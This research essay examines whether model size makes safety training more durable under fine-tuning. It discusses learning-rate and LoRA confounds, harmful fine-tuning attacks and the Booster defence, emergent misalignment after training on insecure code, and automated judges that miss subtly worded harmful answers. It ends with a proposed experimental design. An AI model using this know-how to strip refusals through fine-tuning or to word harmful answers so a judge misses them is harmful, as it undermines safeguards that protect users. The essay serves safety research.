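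The effect of a learning rate depends on the width of the network. Under Adam, a common optimiser, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of how large its gradient is. If one unit adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, and every weight moves by 0.0001 in the same direction, its output changes by 0.1. With 8,000 inputs it changes by 0.8. A rate that suits a narrow model can therefore be too high for a wide one. (This example is for full fine-tuning. The arithmetic is different for LoRA, but the best rate can still vary between models.)

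Canale used the same learning rate at every size, while Schreiber and Goldstein used rules of thumb to set it for each model. Either method can distort the comparison, because a shared rate may be too high for some models and too low for others, and a rule of thumb may adjust the rate too much or too little.

A fixed LoRA rank also gives a larger model less freedom to change relative to its size but more in absolute terms. For a square weight matrix with d rows, LoRA with rank r trains 2r/d times as many weights as the matrix holds. At rank 16, that is 3.1% for a matrix with 1,024 rows and 0.4% for one with 8,192. In Canale's pilot, rank 16 added weights equal to just under 2% of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's parameters and 0.3% of the 72-billion-parameter model's. But 0.3% of 72 billion is about 216 million, at least 20 times as many weights as were added to the small model. It isn't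 clear whether the relative or the absolute amount matters for durability.

Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the comparison. They divide many of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. If tokens are spread evenly, each expert is trained on only a sixteenth of the fine-tuning data, whereas every layer of an ordinary model is trained on all of it.

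### What to hold equal

A large model can seem to keep its traits less well than a small one after the same number of fine-tuning steps, but better when the two are compared at the same task performance. A search for the most damaging fine-tuning settings may remove nearly all refusals from both. These results can all be correct because each comparison measures something different.

| Held equal | Question | Main risk |
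|---|---|---|
| Data, steps and settings | What happens if a customer uses this recipe on either model? | The recipe may suit one size better |
| Performance on the new task | How much of a trait does a given amount of new skill cost? | A weak model may never reach the target |
| Effort spent on finding the best settings | How much damage can a determined person do? | A long search can hide differences in speed |

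A company choosing a model for a fixed fine-tuning service needs to compare models fine-tuned with the same settings. Comparing models at equal task performance is more informative for testing whether size itself makes traits more durable, because it removes much of the effect of learning speed. This comparison requires copies of each model saved throughout fine-tuning, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with open models, and a performance target that every model can reach.

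The result of a search depends on how much effort the attacker can make. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, a method meant to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning, on Qwen3-8B. When they limited the attack to 64 steps on data with 2% harmful examples, the ordinary model scored 0.56 for harmfulness, and the protected model scored 0.07 after they tuned the defence. Under the full attack, every protected version they tested scored at least 0.82. Booster would have looked very effective in a test with only the limited attack and would have shown no benefit in one with only the full attack.

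The search also has to be equally thorough for each model. Hossain and colleagues used 40 trials per attack for their main models. For Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B, they used 30 and tried only one or two kinds of attack. The less thorough search would tend to understate the damage to these larger models, so it doesn't weaken the finding that they are vulnerable too.

### Measurement errors that vary with size

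Tests that most models pass can hide differences. On aiXamine, an older collection of safety tests, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 93.3% and the largest 92.2%, a gap of 1.1 points instead of 8.3. Deniz and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to scores being close to the maximum. The aiXamine score also averages seven tests of whether a model refuses with two tests for harmful language in its answers. Across the models they tested, rankings by this average and on the new prompts were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.02), but the correlation was 0.67 when only the seven refusal tests were used.

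The new prompts probably exaggerate the gap, though, because Deniz and colleagues favoured prompts on which models disagreed. The two Gemma models could differ by well under 8.3 points on ordinary harmful requests.

Small models can also look safe because they misunderstand a request or can't write a useful answer. Before any tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored about half as high for harmfulness as the chat version, which Hossain and colleagues attribute mainly to its difficulty in following instructions. Formatting errors can also lower scores on capability tests. Llama-3-8B with the TAR protection scored 27 points lower on MMLU-Pro than the ordinary version, and about 8 of those points came from answers in the wrong format. Canale checked whether models were competent enough before testing them for sycophancy. Only three of five Qwen3 sizes passed, so Canale left the sycophancy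 test out of the replication.

Excluding incoherent answers can hide a difference between models. Suppose two models each give 100 answers. The small model gives 40 incoherent answers and 6 that are coherent but misaligned. The large model gives 10 incoherent answers and 9 that are coherent but misaligned. Both models have a misalignment rate of 10% among coherent answers, but the rates among all answers are 6% and 9%. If a paper reports the number of incoherent answers, readers can calculate both rates.

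Language models usually do the grading, and they make mistakes. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini rate the same 100 completions from 0 to 10, and their ratings differed by 2.27 points on average. Averaging over the 720 completions for each model removes most of the random disagreement, but not a consistent bias. On the 100-completion sample, both judges rated the completions from models trained on insecure code as better aligned than those from models trained on secure code, the reverse of the study's main result. The researchers had chosen the sample to include about equal numbers of low, middle and high ratings, so it wasn't meant to reproduce that result. But the sample also can't show that a second judge would rank the 13 models in the same order.

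A measurement bias that changes with model size can create a trend by itself. Suppose a small and a large model each give misaligned answers 10% of the time. The judge catches 90% of these answers from the small model but only 70% from the large one, because the large model words them more subtly. It also wrongly flags 2% of good answers from both. The measured rates are then 10.8% for the small model and 8.8% for the large one, so the large model looks safer. Harmful answers that open with an ethical warning, like those from Gemma 3, could mislead a judge in this way.

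Differences between runs of the same model also add uncertainty. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the two runs of each open model on code differed by an average of 0.62 points. Six of the 12 open models had average scores closer to zero than that.

### How much 13 models can show

Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation of 0.67 between size and emergent misalignment after training on insecure code comes from 13 models. To find the uncertainty in a correlation r, statisticians convert it to

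z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. Here z is 0.81 and the standard error is 0.32, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.19 to 1.43. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is 0.19 to 0.89. Size could explain as little as 4% of the variation between models or as much as 79%.

The models aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version share their pretraining, for example, and so do two of the Llama models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation might come from the largest models or from differences between model families.

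The published scores for each model show how much the correlation between size and score depends on the largest models. The table uses each model's average score across runs and the logarithm of its size, which gives a correlation of 0.75 for all 13 models, slightly higher than the published 0.67.

| Models | Number | Correlation | 95% interval if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.92 |
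| Without GPT-4o | 12 | 0.74 | 0.29 to 0.92 |
| Without the two DeepSeek models | 11 | 0.61 | 0.01 to 0.89 |
| Without all four models of 200 billion or more | 9 | 0.34 | −0.42 to 0.82 |

Most of the evidence for a trend comes from the four largest models, two of which are versions of the same DeepSeek model. Without these four, the data are compatible with a strong positive trend, no trend or a moderate negative one. The remaining nine models are too few to tell whether size has an effect below 200 billion parameters.

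The correlation hardly depends on the outside estimate of GPT-4o's size. It would be 0.73 if GPT-4o had 100 billion parameters and 0.78 if it had a trillion. The estimate matters more for the proposed threshold of about 200 billion parameters. If GPT-4o has 100 billion, it would be well below that threshold and yet clearly affected.

The trend weakens if only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, are counted. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion, and the Qwen3 models with 30 billion use 3 billion. Among the ten Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, the correlation is 0.80 with total parameters but 0.49 with active parameters, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.86 for the latter. Schreiber and Goldstein chose total parameters because all of them might influence what a model learns. That is plausible, but if size is the main cause,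 the trend shouldn't depend so heavily on this choice.

Comparisons within model families support an effect of size more strongly. The average shift rose with each increase in size among the post-trained Qwen3 models, and the larger models also shifted more among the Llama-3.1 base models and GPT-OSS. The only exception was the post-trained Llama pair, in which the larger model shifted slightly less, but those two models come from different releases. Larger models are probably more susceptible after this particular training, but the correlation alone is weak evidence of that.

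### A design that separates size from alignment

To separate the two, researchers would have to do the alignment training themselves and vary the amount at every model size. They could train copies of each of the seven Qwen2.5 base models, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 safety examples. Ordinary instructions would bring every copy's total to 20,000 examples, so that more safety data wouldn't also mean longer training. The smaller safety sets would be random samples of the largest, to keep the style and range of harms similar. With three random seeds for each combination, this gives 84 aligned models.

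The researchers would then fine-tune separate copies of each model on harmless instructions, openly harmful answers and reckless medical advice, for a total of 252 runs. They would choose the learning rate for each size beforehand, using the same number of trials and judging only how well the model learned the new data. They would save ten checkpoints during each run so that they could compare models both after the same number of steps and at the same task performance. They would search for the most damaging settings in a separate experiment, with the same budget for every model.

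Each saved copy would answer 1,000 harmful requests and several hundred that only sound harmful, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. People would grade a sample of answers from models of every size to check whether the automatic judge makes more mistakes on some sizes than on others. Canale also suggests planting known faults in the models and measuring how many the tests find.

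A simple analysis would fit

L = a + b·s + c·d + e·s·d

where L is the log-odds of a safe answer after fine-tuning. The size s is 0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and rises by 1 for each tenfold increase, and the dose d runs from 0 for no safety data to 3 for the most. The coefficient b is the effect of size without safety data, c is the effect of each extra dose at 7 billion parameters, and e shows whether safety data help larger models more. If c is 0.8 and e is 0.3, each extra dose adds 0.8 to the log-odds at 7 billion parameters and 1.1 at 70 billion.

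Fitting the same equation to the earlier results would show how much of each effect existed before fine-tuning. The models trained without safety data would be the controls for measuring how much of the safety training lasted.

More seeds and test questions can't make up for having few model sizes. Suppose the average results at these seven sizes scatter around the fitted line by 0.3 in log-odds. The 95% margin of error for the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in size is then about 0.4, so an improvement from 80% to 85% safe answers (0.35 in log-odds) would be too small to detect reliably.

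Compute isn't the main obstacle. The 67 main runs in Canale's pilot took only 68 GPU-hours, though most stopped early and used two-choice questions. The proposed design would need far more, but still very little compared with pretraining a large model.

The Qwen2.5 models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment on a more uniform family. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order, although the smallest are probably too weak for a meaningful test of refusals. If b had the same sign in both families, differences in pretraining data would be less likely to explain that sign.
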